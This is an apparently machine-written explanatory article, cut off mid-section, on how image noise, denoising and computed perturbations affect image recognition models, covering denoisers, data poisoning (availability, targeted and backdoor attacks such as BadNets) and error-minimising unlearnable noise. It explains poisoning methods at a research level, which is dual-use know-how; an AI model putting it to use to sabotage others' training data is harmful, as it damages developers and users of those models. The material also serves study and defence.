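# Adding and removing image noise to corrupt or manipulate the training data of recognition models

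## Image noise, denoising and the making of a training set

A recognition model is a computer program, today almost always a neural network, that names what an image shows, such as an object's class or a person's identity. It learns to do this from a training set, a large collection of labelled images. Developers adjust the program until its answers match the labels. Anyone who can change the pixels in these images can therefore change what the model learns, sometimes without making any change a person would notice.

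The usual ways to corrupt or manipulate a recognition model's training images are to add noise and to remove it. Both often happen by accident, in cameras and in the software that prepares datasets. Outsiders also do both deliberately to sabotage a model or train it to give a response they have chosen, and people who do not want companies training on their photographs do so to make the photographs useless for training. Researchers call the deliberate cases data poisoning, which means altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves differently.

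### Random noise

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format each pixel of a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue, and each runs from 0 to 255. *Enhancing rice leaf images* (2025), an overview of denoising for crop photographs, defines noise as random variation in those numbers that has nothing to do with the scene. The standard model is one line:

$$y = x + n$$

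where $x$ is the clean image, $n$ the noise and $y$ the image that anybody actually gets to see.

Most denoising research uses Gaussian noise, where $n$ is drawn independently for each pixel value from a bell curve centred on zero, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Heat in the sensor and its circuits produces noise close to this. At $\sigma = 10$, about two thirds of the pixel values end up within 10 levels of their true values. The model is popular partly because it is convenient. Sánchez-Beeckman and Buades (2026), in *Learned Nonlocal Feature Matching and Filtering for RAW Image Denoising*, call it an ideal testbed for denoising methods but note that the noise in real photographs differs from it substantially.

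Much of the noise in a photograph comes from light itself. Light reaches the sensor as separate photons, and the number that land on a pixel during an exposure varies by chance even if the scene does not change. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the noise depends on the brightness. An experiment in *Information-computation trade-offs in non-linear transforms* (2025) simulates this by replacing each pixel value $I$ with half of a Poisson draw whose mean is $2I$. The standard deviation is then $\sqrt{I/2}$, which is 5 levels for a dark pixel of value 50 and 10 levels for a bright one of value 200. The bright pixel is noisier in absolute terms, but its noise is only 5% of its value, against 10% for the dark pixel, which is why grain shows up in the shadows. *ReTiDe* (2025), a paper on denoising hardware for film, explains that better electronics cannot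 remove photon noise, because it originates outside the sensor and sets a minimum noise level for every photograph.

A real camera produces both kinds at once. Engineers call the photon part shot noise and the circuit part read noise. *MSSIDD* (2024), a benchmark for denoising across different sensors, combines them in a Gaussian whose variance, $\sigma_{shot}^2 x + \sigma_{read}^2$, rises with brightness $x$.

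Salt-and-pepper noise is cruder. A broken sensor element, a faulty memory location, a timing error during digitisation or a fault in transmission knocks single pixels to pure black or pure white and leaves their neighbours alone. *Information-computation trade-offs in non-linear transforms* gives each of the two outcomes a probability of 25/510, so that roughly one pixel in ten goes bad. The true value of such a pixel is gone, whereas Gaussian noise only shifts it. (The equation $y = x + n$ still holds formally, with $n$ equal to $-x$ or $255 - x$, but the noise is then no longer independent of the picture.)

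### Computed noise and the perturbation budget

Random noise carries no information about an image's label. Photos of a dog and a cat taken with the same camera in the same light have the same kind of grain. A perturbation, meaning noise computed or designed for a purpose, can differ systematically between dog photos and cat photos. Its maker chooses the value of $n$ at every pixel, often by testing changes on a surrogate model, a network that substitutes for the unknown model someone else will train later.

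The maker limits the size of the perturbation $n$ so that the picture still looks normal. This limit, called the perturbation budget, is usually 8/255 for every pixel value. The fraction comes from software that rescales brightness from 0–255 to 0–1. On the original scale, it allows a change of eight levels up or down, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, because the scale stops at zero. The limit is written $\|n\|_\infty \leq 8/255$, where the norm is the largest change to any pixel value in the image.

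Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, work within this budget and report that researchers commonly consider it imperceptible. The budget is more a convention than a measured threshold, since the same pattern is easier to see on clear sky than on gravel. Some methods limit the total change instead. Two of the rival methods that Liu and colleagues test keep the Euclidean length of $n$ (the square root of the summed squares) within 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard research set of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). A length of 1 spread evenly over them changes each value by about 4.6 levels.

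A change of eight levels is small even compared with ordinary grain. In *An empirical study on the effects of different types of noise*, Paranhos da Costa, Contato and colleagues (2016) tested classifiers on Gaussian noise from $\sigma = 10$ to $\sigma = 50$, and even the mildest setting moves some 42% of pixel values by more than eight levels. If a perturbation within the budget harms a model more than grain does, the cause must be its pattern rather than its size.

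### How denoisers work

Denoising estimates the clean picture $x$ from the noisy picture $y$. Many combinations of $x$ and the noise $n$ add up to the same $y$, so the estimate depends on an assumption about what pictures look like, and the main methods differ in that assumption. Milanfar and Delbracio (2024), in *Denoising*, describe a denoiser as a family of operations with a strength setting that rises with the amount of noise. They write that an ideal denoiser returns the picture unchanged when the setting is zero, but acknowledge that most denoisers in use are not ideal.

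The median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the values in a small square around it. If eight neighbours are at 100 and a fault has pushed the centre pixel to 255, the median is 100 and the fault vanishes, whereas a plain average would give 117 and leave a smudge. *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation* (2026) singles out the median filter for salt-and-pepper noise, especially where few pixels are bad. The filter also tends to remove real detail much smaller than the square, such as an eyelash or a thin wire.

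Non-local means, which Buades and co-workers introduced in 2005, exploits repetition. A brick wall contains much the same brick many times over, each time with different noise, so averaging the copies keeps the brick and cancels the noise (sixteen independent copies cut it to a quarter). The algorithm takes the patch $P_i$ around pixel $i$, compares it with the patch around every pixel $j$ in a wider window, and computes

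$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_j e^{-\|P_i - P_j\|^2/h^2}\, y_j$$

Here $h$ sets the strength of the denoising and $Z_i$ makes the weights sum to one. Patches that closely resemble $P_i$ get large weights, and dissimilar ones get weights near zero. Paranhos da Costa and colleagues used the filter with 7 × 7 pixel patches, a 21 × 21 pixel window and $h = 25$.

BM3D, from 2007, uses the same repetition but does more than average the patches. It gathers similar patches into a stack and applies a transform that expresses the stack as a sum of standard patterns, each weighted by a coefficient. Structure that the patches share is concentrated in a few large coefficients, while noise is spread thinly over all of them, so setting the small coefficients to zero removes mostly noise. The algorithm then transforms the stack back, returns the patches to their places and averages them where they overlap.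 *ReTiDe* explains that BM3D does this twice. The first pass gives a pilot estimate, and the second uses that estimate to decide how far to shrink each coefficient, which is called Wiener filtering.

A denoising network has no hand-written rule about patches. Its developers take clean images, add noise themselves, and adjust the network's weights $\theta$ until the output comes as close as possible to the originals:

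$$\min_\theta \sum_i \|F_\theta(x_i + n_i) - x_i\|^2$$

DnCNN, a 2017 network, learns to predict the noise in an image rather than the clean image, and the predicted noise is then subtracted. Sánchez-Beeckman and Buades say it considerably outperforms the classical methods. Such a network learns what to remove from pairs of noisy and clean images, so it can fail to remove kinds of noise that its training data lacks. It also tends to blur. When several clean images could have produced the same noisy one, their average gives the lowest squared error, and Milanfar and Delbracio say this is why detail is lost when the noise is heavy.

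A diffusion model takes denoising to an extreme. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models*, describe a forward process that mixes an image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise over many small steps, so that after $t$ steps

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is pure noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. At $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.9$ the picture keeps about 95% of its contrast; by the last step nothing recognisable remains. A network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. To generate a new image, the software starts from pure noise and runs the steps in reverse, taking away a little of the predicted noise each time. To clean an existing image, an operator adds noise only part of the way and runs the reverse steps from there. The added noise drowns small irregularities, and the model then fills in detail from what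 it has learned about images in general. That detail is plausible, but it need not match what the camera recorded.

### How a recognition model learns

Recognition models learn by the same recipe as denoising networks, with a label as the target in place of a clean picture. For each image the network outputs a probability for every possible label, and a loss function turns the mistake into a number. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label: a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01, one of 0.5 costs 0.69, and one of 0.01 costs 4.6. Training is the search for the weights with the lowest average loss,

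$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(y_i),\, c_i\big)$$

with $c_i$ the label of image $i$ and $y_i$ the image as it stands in the training set, noise included. The software works through the images in small batches. For every weight it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and it moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Liu and colleagues make 100 passes through the whole set. Developers then try the model on images that played no part in training, and the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly is its clean test accuracy. A ResNet-18, a common network of modest size, reached about 92% on CIFAR-10 in their runs on unaltered training data.

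The formula contains no term for why a label is right, so using any cue that predicts the label can lower the loss. Ears and fur may predict "dog", but a faint stripe across every dog picture may predict it equally well and be much easier to learn. A shortcut is an easy cue that predicts the label in the training set but not in the world.

### From the camera to the training set

A camera's sensor turns photons into charge, and the camera records the charge as a number, typically of 10 to 14 bits, as *NeRF in the Dark* (2021) describes. Shot noise and read noise enter during these steps. The camera's software then usually denoises the raw recording, according to *MSSIDD*. Each sensor element measures only one colour, so the software next fills in the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) points out that this step correlates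 the noise in nearby pixels, so the textbook model, which draws noise independently for each pixel, no longer describes it.

White balance, tone curves and sharpening change the values again. *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024) warns that noise is much harder to remove after the full chain of processing than before it. Finally, JPEG compression discards some fine detail to save space. The "clean" image that a poisoning experiment starts from has therefore usually been through several rounds of noise and denoising.

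An image's owner can run a tool that adds a perturbation before she uploads the file, which is the last point at which she controls the pixels. Many platforms shrink and recompress the images they receive. A scraper, a program that copies images from websites in bulk, may then collect the picture without her permission, one of the concerns behind *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). An outsider can also poison the dataset at this stage, for instance by buying expired web domains to which it still points. *SAGE* (2026) cites this method as proof that poisoning at web scale is practical.

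To have any effect, a perturbation has to survive both the preparation of the dataset and the changes made to images during training. The dataset's builders resize the images, because many models need inputs of one fixed size. Shrinking merges neighbouring pixels, which weakens any pattern finer than the new grid. The builders may also filter out poor pictures or run a denoiser over the whole collection. During training, Liu and colleagues, like most developers, apply random crops and horizontal flips, so the network seldom gets exactly the same picture twice. Labels come from annotators, captions or another program, and the person who altered the pixels often has no control over them. For this reason, the US standards agency NIST (2025) regards clean-label poisoning, in which every altered image keeps its correct label, as a realistic threat.

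### Aims and actors

People who manipulate training images usually have one of three aims. An availability attack lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary images, ideally until the model is unusable. A targeted attack makes the model wrong about one or a few chosen images, such as a particular person's face. A backdoor attack teaches the model to give a chosen output whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. In BadNets (2017), which NIST counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack, Gu and co-workers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to the class they wanted. The trained model then assigned images with the patch to that class.

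Developers can notice some of these attacks more easily than others. NIST observes that an availability attack usually shows up in routine accuracy figures. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) calls targeted attacks insidious because overall accuracy hardly changes. A backdoored model likewise performs normally until the trigger appears. All three attacks work through training. Adding a perturbation to an image that a trained model has to classify is a different attack, called evasion, which leaves the model unchanged.

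Image degradation can be accidental or deliberate, and different actors can have similar aims. Accidental degradation can come from a cheap surveillance camera, the example that Paranhos da Costa and colleagues give, or from an engineer who sets a filter too strong. A hostile outsider may pursue any of the three aims. An owner protecting her pictures wants something very close to an availability attack on whoever trains on them without permission. She perturbs the images to make them unlearnable examples, so that a model trained on them learns little that works on clean images.

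The terms depend on whose side the writer takes. In most of the security literature, the attacker is the person who alters the data. Liu and colleagues take the owner's side, so they call the person who adds the noise the defender and the scraper who trains on the images the attacker. They also list other names for unlearnable examples, including availability attacks, generalization attacks and delusive attacks. Li and colleagues accept that the technique resembles availability poisoning but distinguish it by its intent, which is protection rather than sabotage. However, intent can't be determined from the pixels, and they warn that the technique could serve anti-competitive or malicious ends. Denoising is similarly ambiguous, because a developer who strips perturbations from a training set may be repairing sabotage or overriding an owner's refusal to let the images be used, depending on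 who added the perturbations.

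## What ordinary noise and ordinary denoising do to a trained recogniser

Even unintentional noise can make a recognition model less accurate, by hiding the features that distinguish the classes or by making images look unlike those the model was trained on. Denoising repairs some of this damage, but it also removes detail, sometimes including detail that separates one class from another.

### Familiar and unfamiliar noise

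An unfamiliar kind of noise can make a trained network much less accurate. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with neural networks on photographs degraded in twelve ways, including blur, low contrast and uniform noise (a random shift at each pixel, with every size of shift up to a limit equally likely). People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then picked one of 16 categories, such as bird, car or bottle. The three networks had trained on ImageNet, a standard research collection of labelled photographs. They did about as well as people when only the colours changed. People did better on all the other distortions, and by a wide margin on uniform noise and blur. Under strong uniform noise, one of the networks, ResNet-152, labelled almost every picture a bottle.

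Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on distorted pictures, one network for each distortion. Each network beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance (6.25%, or one in sixteen) on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person.

More variety in training didn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on everything except uniform noise and another on everything except salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on all the conditions they had trained on, but they reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the missing noise, compared with more than 70% for a network trained specifically on that noise. The uniform-noise pictures were also grey and low in contrast, but that can't explain much of the failure, since the network that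 hadn't seen uniform noise had trained on grey pictures and on low-contrast pictures.

The experiment showed that a network can be excellent on one kind of noise and useless on another that people can barely tell from it. These are old results from ResNet-50s trained on about a fifth of ImageNet, and the scores don't indicate how well a current model would handle noise that was absent from its training data.

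When a model trained on clean images fails on noisy ones, the cause might be the mismatch between training and test images, or the noise might have made the classes harder to tell apart for any model, even one trained on the same noise. Paranhos da Costa and colleagues designed their 2016 experiment to separate these explanations. They made clean, noisy and denoised versions of two image collections, trained a separate classifier on each version, and tested every classifier on every version. They added Gaussian, Poisson or salt-and-pepper noise, each at five strengths.

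For each type of noise in the test images, the classifier trained on that same noise did best, so a mismatch between training and test noise hurt performance. But every classifier trained and tested on matching noise still did worse than the one trained and tested on clean images, so the noise had also made the classes harder to separate. Denoising both the training and test images usually helped, but didn't restore performance to the clean level. The researchers think the filters had probably smoothed away useful detail and texture.

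A classifier trained on denoised pictures also did badly on noisy ones. Denoising a training set therefore creates a new mismatch unless the same denoiser runs on every picture the finished model receives.

This experiment is even further from current practice than the one by Geirhos and colleagues. Instead of neural networks, it used linear support vector machines, which separate classes with a flat boundary, and gave them hand-designed summaries of texture or edge direction. One summary compares each pixel with its eight nearest neighbours, so pixel noise damages it directly. The median filter was also severe, with a square of 11 × 11 pixels. Such a filter erases a light mark on an even dark background unless the mark fills at least 61 of the 121 pixels. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the filter's size rather than from denoising in general.

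### Why denoising cannot add information

A theorem from information theory limits what any denoiser can achieve. Write $c$ for the label, $y$ for the noisy image and $z$ for the denoised image. The denoiser computes $z$ from $y$ without access to the label, so the three form a chain, $c \to y \to z$. The data processing inequality is then

$$I(c; z) \leq I(c; y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. With ten equally common classes it can't exceed about 3.3 bits, the amount needed to name the class outright. Whatever the noisy image contains about its class, the denoised image contains at most as much.

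Suppose two noisy pictures are identical except for a few thin lines, the whiskers, that appear in only one of them. If a filter smooths both into the same picture, no later step can tell them apart. If they still differ after filtering, a classifier could also have told them apart before it.

The same holds for errors, as Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove for two classes in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*. The best possible classifier for raw images makes no more errors than the best possible classifier for processed ones, because the first could run the denoiser itself and then classify the result in the same way as the second.

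Developers commonly denoise images before classification and often report gains. This is consistent with the result above, which concerns the best possible classifier, one that uses the exact probability of every image under every class. A real classifier has to estimate what the classes look like from a limited number of examples, and processing can make that estimation easier even while it discards information.

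### Why denoising can help anyway

Turgeman and Tirer work this out for a simplified problem with two equally common classes. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, where each point represents an image and each dimension a pixel value. The classifier estimates the centre of each class by averaging its training images, then assigns a new image to the class with the nearer centre. With enough training images this becomes the best possible classifier, so a poor choice of classifier can't explain any benefit from processing.

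How hard the problem is depends on the separation $S$. It is half the distance between the true centres, divided by the spread $\sigma$ of each cloud, and squared. With $m$ training images in each class, the error rate is approximately

$$\text{error} \approx Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac{1}{m} + \frac{d}{4S}\cdot\frac{1}{m^2}}}\right)$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds $t$. As $m$ grows, the terms containing it vanish and the error falls to $Q(\sqrt{S})$, which nobody can beat. With few images, a large $d$ makes the denominator large and pushes the error up.

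The processing they study reduces the number of dimensions by discarding only directions in which the classes don't differ, so the distance between the class centres stays the same. They prove that, for balanced classes, this lowers the approximate error for any finite number of training images. They also show that such a reduction can be learned from unlabelled images, without knowing the centres in advance.

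When the centres are four standard deviations apart ($S = 4$), with 1,000 dimensions and 50 training images per class, the denominator is $\sqrt{3.545} \approx 1.88$ and the error is $Q(1.06)$, or about 14%. Cutting the dimensions to 100 without losing any separation lowers the error to about 4%.

This happens because errors in the estimated centres add up across coordinates. After averaging 50 images, each coordinate of an estimated centre is off by only about $0.14\sigma$. Over 1,000 coordinates, these errors put the estimated centre about $4.5\sigma$ from the true one, which is more than the $4\sigma$ between the true centres. Over 100 coordinates, the error is about $1.4\sigma$.

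Real denoisers usually remove some useful information too. Suppose the cut to 100 dimensions also halves the separation, to $S = 2$. Turgeman and Tirer's theorem about gains doesn't cover this case, since it assumes $S$ stays the same, but their error formula still applies. The table gives the results.

| Images per class | Raw images ($S=4$, $d=1{,}000$) | Processed, separation kept ($S=4$, $d=100$) | Processed, separation halved ($S=2$, $d=100$) |
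|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.4% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 3.0% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| Unlimited | 2.3% | 2.3% | 7.9% |

With 50 images per class, even the damaging version of the processing is slightly better than none. Above about 75 images per class, the raw images give better results, and with unlimited data the lost detail more than triples the error. The formula is approximate and gets less accurate as the dimension falls, so the figures for 100 dimensions are less exact than they look. In simulations that cut 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 without changing the separation, Turgeman and Tirer found that the formula closely matched the measured gains.

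Because a denoiser doesn't reduce the number of pixels and photographs don't form round clouds of data points, Turgeman and Tirer tested whether the pattern holds for real networks. They added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on it, with and without a DnCNN denoiser in front. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 levels, and was the same strength in the training and test images. The denoiser was trained on 15,000 clean, unlabelled pictures outside the classifier's training set.

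| Training images | Error on noisy images | Error after denoising |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.12% | 63.32% |
| 5,000 | 60.43% | 49.79% |
| 10,000 | 46.15% | 42.43% |
| 35,000 | 35.77% | 33.83% |

Denoising helped at every training-set size, most at 5,000 images, where it removed nearly a fifth of the errors. At 35,000 it removed about a twentieth. The benefit rose and then fell as the training set grew, which fits the theory. With very few images the classifier is close to guessing even if they are denoised, and with a great many it can learn to cope with the noise by itself.

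A less obvious prediction of the theory is that the largest relative gain is bigger when the images are less noisy. The experimental results match this: the best reduction in errors was about 18% at a noise level of 0.25 and about 14% at 0.4.

Clean pictures aren't essential to the gain. The original denoiser had learned from 15,000 clean pictures that the plain classifier never had. Turgeman and Tirer repeated the test with a denoiser that learned only from noisy pictures, using a formula that estimates the squared error without the clean originals, and got similar results.

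Even with denoising, however, the model did far worse than the same kind of network trained on clean CIFAR-10, which has an error of about 10%. At 35,000 images, denoising recovered about 2 of the roughly 26 percentage points lost to noise. The model had trained on exactly the noise used in testing, and this recent result shows that strong noise can greatly reduce accuracy even then.

More drastic processing worked better. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, Turgeman and Tirer replaced each noisy picture with 256 numbers from an encoder, a network trained without labels to summarise images. With noise of 50 levels, the error dropped from 80% to 49% with 5,000 training images, and from 40% to 37% with 50,000. The classifier also changed, from a ResNet-50 to a smaller network, so the encoder may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result is consistent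 with the explanation that processing helps by leaving the classifier less to estimate.

### Denoising for a model that is already trained

In those experiments, the classifier was both trained and tested on denoised images. Developers don't always have that option. They may have a finished model and new images that are grainy, and the quickest remedy is to run the images through a standard denoiser before giving them to the model.

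*Dirty Pixels* (Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues, 2017) tested this remedy with realistic noise, simulating the measured noise and lens blur of a Nexus 5 phone camera on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet. Inception-v4, one of the strongest recognition models of its time, labelled 80.2% of the original pictures correctly. Noise lowered that to 78.1% in the light of an ordinary room (96 lux) and to 45.5% in very dim light (3 lux).

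They then compared several remedies in four difficult settings. Two had only noise, and two also had blur, either from a point somewhat away from the centre of the lens or from its edge, where blur is worst. For the blurred pictures they used half-quadratic splitting, a classical method that removes blur and noise together.

| Treatment | 3 lux | 6 lux | 6 lux, off-centre blur | 6 lux, edge blur |
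|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 63.6% | 61.1% | 37.7% |
| Non-local means | 32.2% | 56.0% | – | – |
| BM3D | 47.4% | 67.0% | – | – |
| Half-quadratic splitting | – | – | 48.6% | 36.2% |
| Further training on degraded pictures | 64.5% | 73.2% | 68.3% | 61.0% |
| Denoiser and model trained together | 69.6% | 74.8% | 71.1% | 66.0% |

Two of the three conventional methods lowered accuracy. Non-local means lowered it by 13 percentage points in the dimmest light, and half-quadratic splitting lowered it by 12 points under moderate blur. The third, BM3D, raised it by 2 to 3 points. Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on degraded pictures, raised it by 7 to 23 points.

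The table doesn't show that denoising is generally worse than fine-tuning, because Diamond and colleagues applied the conventional denoisers only to the test pictures. The model had never trained on images with the smoothness these denoisers produce, and Paranhos da Costa and colleagues had already found that this sort of mismatch hurts performance. A fairer comparison would also have fine-tuned Inception-v4 on the output of BM3D.

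For the bottom row, Diamond and colleagues placed a small denoising network in front of Inception-v4 and trained the two together, adjusting the denoiser to improve the labels. Its output scored worse on the usual measure, peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the average squared error per pixel falls. The pictures were grainier than BM3D's but kept more fine detail. In one example, the model classified a noisy photograph of jelly beans as a library, and as a vending machine after BM3D had denoised it. The jointly trained denoiser restored the texture of the beans, and the model then correctly classified the picture as confectionery.

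Conventional denoising did better in another study from the same year. Wu, Timofte and colleagues (2017), in *On the Relation between Color Image Denoising and Classification*, added Gaussian noise to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and gave them to two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, without retraining either. AlexNet labelled 59.2% of the clean pictures correctly and 30.8% of those with noise of 50 levels. Colour BM3D raised the latter figure to 52.2%, and the study's own denoising network raised it to 53.6%. For VGG-16, the same noise lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 49.6%, and both denoisers raised it to between 60% and 61%.

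The two studies suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the denoiser. BM3D raised accuracy in both. Wu and colleagues also told their denoisers exactly how strong the noise was, which usually has to be estimated for real photographs. They too found a case where denoising did harm. With mild noise of 15 levels, a denoiser that treats each colour separately lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 57.8% to 56.7%. When there is little noise to remove, losing detail can easily reduce accuracy more than removing the noise improves it.

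Wu and colleagues report that the networks labelled between 1.4% and 3.5% of the pictures, depending on the network and the noise level, correctly when they were noisy but wrongly both when they were clean and after denoising. They argue that, with 1,000 possible classes, this happens too often to be coincidence, and they take it as a sign that the networks are very sensitive to noise. Overall, the noise caused many more errors than it corrected.

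They also trained a denoiser only to reduce AlexNet's classification errors, keeping AlexNet fixed and not rewarding output that resembled the clean picture. With this denoiser, AlexNet's accuracy at a noise level of 50 was 11.4%, far below the 30.8% it reached without denoising. The 11.4% may be unreliable, because the same table lists 69.6% for AlexNet under milder noise, which is higher than its accuracy on clean pictures and is probably a misprint.

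If the 11.4% figure is right, it contrasts sharply with the success of joint training in *Dirty Pixels*, where the denoiser had first learned to restore pictures and the recognition model could adapt to its output. Either difference might explain the gap.

### Traces of the denoiser's own training

A learned denoiser replaces missing detail with detail that was common in its training pictures. To exploit this, *Deep Class Aware Denoising* (Remez, Litany and colleagues, 2017) trained a general denoising network on 8,000 varied photographs, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each of six classes: faces, pets, flowers, beaches, living rooms and streets. On pictures of its own class, a fine-tuned copy beat the general network by up to 0.4 decibels, which is about 9% less squared error.

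Remez and colleagues then gave each copy pictures from classes it had not been trained on. The street denoiser, applied to a face, left visible flaws around the eye, the cheek and the hair. It made edges too sharp and tended to produce horizontal and vertical ones, which they attribute to the rectangular structures that fill street scenes. The living-room denoiser spoiled a hamster's fur, and the face denoiser smeared the straight edges of a house. Of the six copies, the one trained on a picture's own class most often restored it best.

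So denoised pictures can carry traces of the images that the denoiser learned from, even if nobody designed it to mislead. The measured differences can be small. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned their denoiser for single classes, and they list gains from 0.02 decibels for dining tables to 0.17 for trams. But the average error over all pixels is a poor measure of these traces, because a slight bias towards straight edges barely changes the squared error and can still recur in every picture.

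If one denoiser processes the whole collection, the artifacts it leaves give the model no easy way to tell the classes apart. A denoiser trained on street scenes, for example, will leave overly straight edges on faces and streets alike. The model may still lose useful detail, and it may do badly on pictures that haven't been through the same denoiser.

### When image quality differs between classes

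When noise or denoising depends on the class, a model can use the traces left in the pictures to predict the label. Suppose a developer cleans a labelled training set with the denoisers of Remez and colleagues, using the face denoiser on the folder of faces and the street denoiser on the folder of streets. Each picture may look better, but the traces now match the labels, so a model can lower its training loss by detecting which denoiser was used.

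The data processing inequality does not apply here, because it holds only if the processed image $z$ depends on the label $c$ through the noisy image $y$ alone. In this example the developer chose the denoiser by looking at the label, which breaks the chain $c \to y \to z$, so $z$ can contain more information about the class than $y$ did. The inequality would still apply if a program had chosen the denoiser from the noisy image itself, which Remez and colleagues propose as one option.

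Unprocessed noise can have the same effect. For example, all the pictures of one class might come from an old camera and all those of another from a new one. Unless grain is equally strong in every class, it carries information about the label, and a recogniser can use even a small difference to identify the class.

A simple rule could tell apart two classes of blank CIFAR-10-size pictures, with 3,072 values each, by noise alone, even if the noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 levels in one class and 10.5 in the other. The spread of the values in a single picture gives the noise level to within about 0.13, so a dividing line at 10.25 would identify the class correctly about 97% of the time. Real scenes have their own texture, which makes the noise harder to measure, although full-size photographs also have far more pixels to measure it from.

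None of these studies trained a model on a collection of this kind, so we can only infer how heavily a real network would rely on such a cue. Heavy reliance is plausible, because the networks in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments reacted very differently to kinds of noise that people find similar.

The developer might not notice either, because test pictures set aside from the same collection share the flaw and accuracy on them would look excellent. Accuracy would fall only on pictures from elsewhere, where the old camera was used for both classes or where nobody knows the label in advance and so can't choose the matching denoiser. The defect in quality has become a shortcut of the same kind that a poisoner builds on purpose.

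## Noise computed to stop a model from learning

The mismatched cameras and denoisers just described reveal an image's class by accident. An availability attack does this deliberately with computed noise, within a small perturbation budget and without changing the labels. Of two effective methods published in 2021, one computes noise that makes the training images as easy as possible for a surrogate model, while the other makes them as hard as possible.

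### The two-level problem

The maker acts first and the developer second. The developer will train a network on the perturbed images $x_i + n_i$ in the ordinary way, and the maker wants to choose the perturbations so that this training ends badly:

$$\max_{n_1,\dots,n_N}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\Big[\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\, c\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+n_i),\, c_i\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \|n_i\|_\infty \leq b$$

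The second line is the developer's training formula, where $b$ is the perturbation budget. It gives the weights $\theta^*$ that best fit the perturbed set. The first line is the maker's aim, which is for those weights to have the highest possible average loss on clean images $x$ with labels $c$. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation because one optimisation problem contains another.

*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) describes the problem as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader is a generator, a network that produces a small perturbation for each image, and the follower is a classifier that trains only on the perturbed images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so perturbing every value separately would mean choosing about 154 million numbers. Using a generator means choosing only its weights.

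### Why nobody can solve it exactly for a deep network

Some simpler models can be attacked directly. According to Liu and colleagues, Biggio and co-workers showed in 2012 that a single optimised example could seriously disrupt the training of a support vector machine. Training such a machine is a convex problem, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best possible. An attacker can calculate how that solution shifts when one training example changes.

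Many different sets of weights let a deep network fit the training images about equally well, and the set a developer ends up with depends on the random starting weights and the order of the batches. Testing even one choice of perturbations means training a network from scratch.

The maker would therefore like a gradient, a calculation of how the clean loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. If training has settled at a well-defined minimum, the gradient is

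$$\frac{dL}{dn} = -\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\; H^{-1}\; \frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial \theta\, \partial n}$$

where $L$ is the loss on clean images, $T$ the training loss and $H$ the table of second derivatives of $T$ with respect to every pair of weights. From right to left, the formula takes the effect of a pixel on the training forces, the resulting shift in the weights, and the effect of that shift on clean images. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so $H$ has more than 100 trillion entries, which would fill roughly 500 terabytes. For a deep network $H$ may not even have an inverse, since some changes to the weights leave the loss as it was. KFAC is a way of approximating such a table with much smaller ones.

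The alternative is to trace each pixel's effect through all of training. A run of 100 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 256 has about 19,600 updates, each of which depends on the one before. An exact answer would also hold only for one network and one training run, and the person making the noise knows neither in advance.

Early attempts to stop deep networks from learning had little effect. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) cites one that lowered accuracy only slightly. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by a different group, reports that later methods often needed so much computing that they were hard to use on large collections. Both 2021 methods avoid this difficulty by solving an easier problem.

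### Error-minimising noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues drop the maker's goal from the formula altogether. They look for noise that lowers the training loss, and they train a surrogate at the same time to lower the same loss:

$$\min_\theta\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{\|n_i\|_\infty \leq b}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+n_i),\, c_i\big)$$

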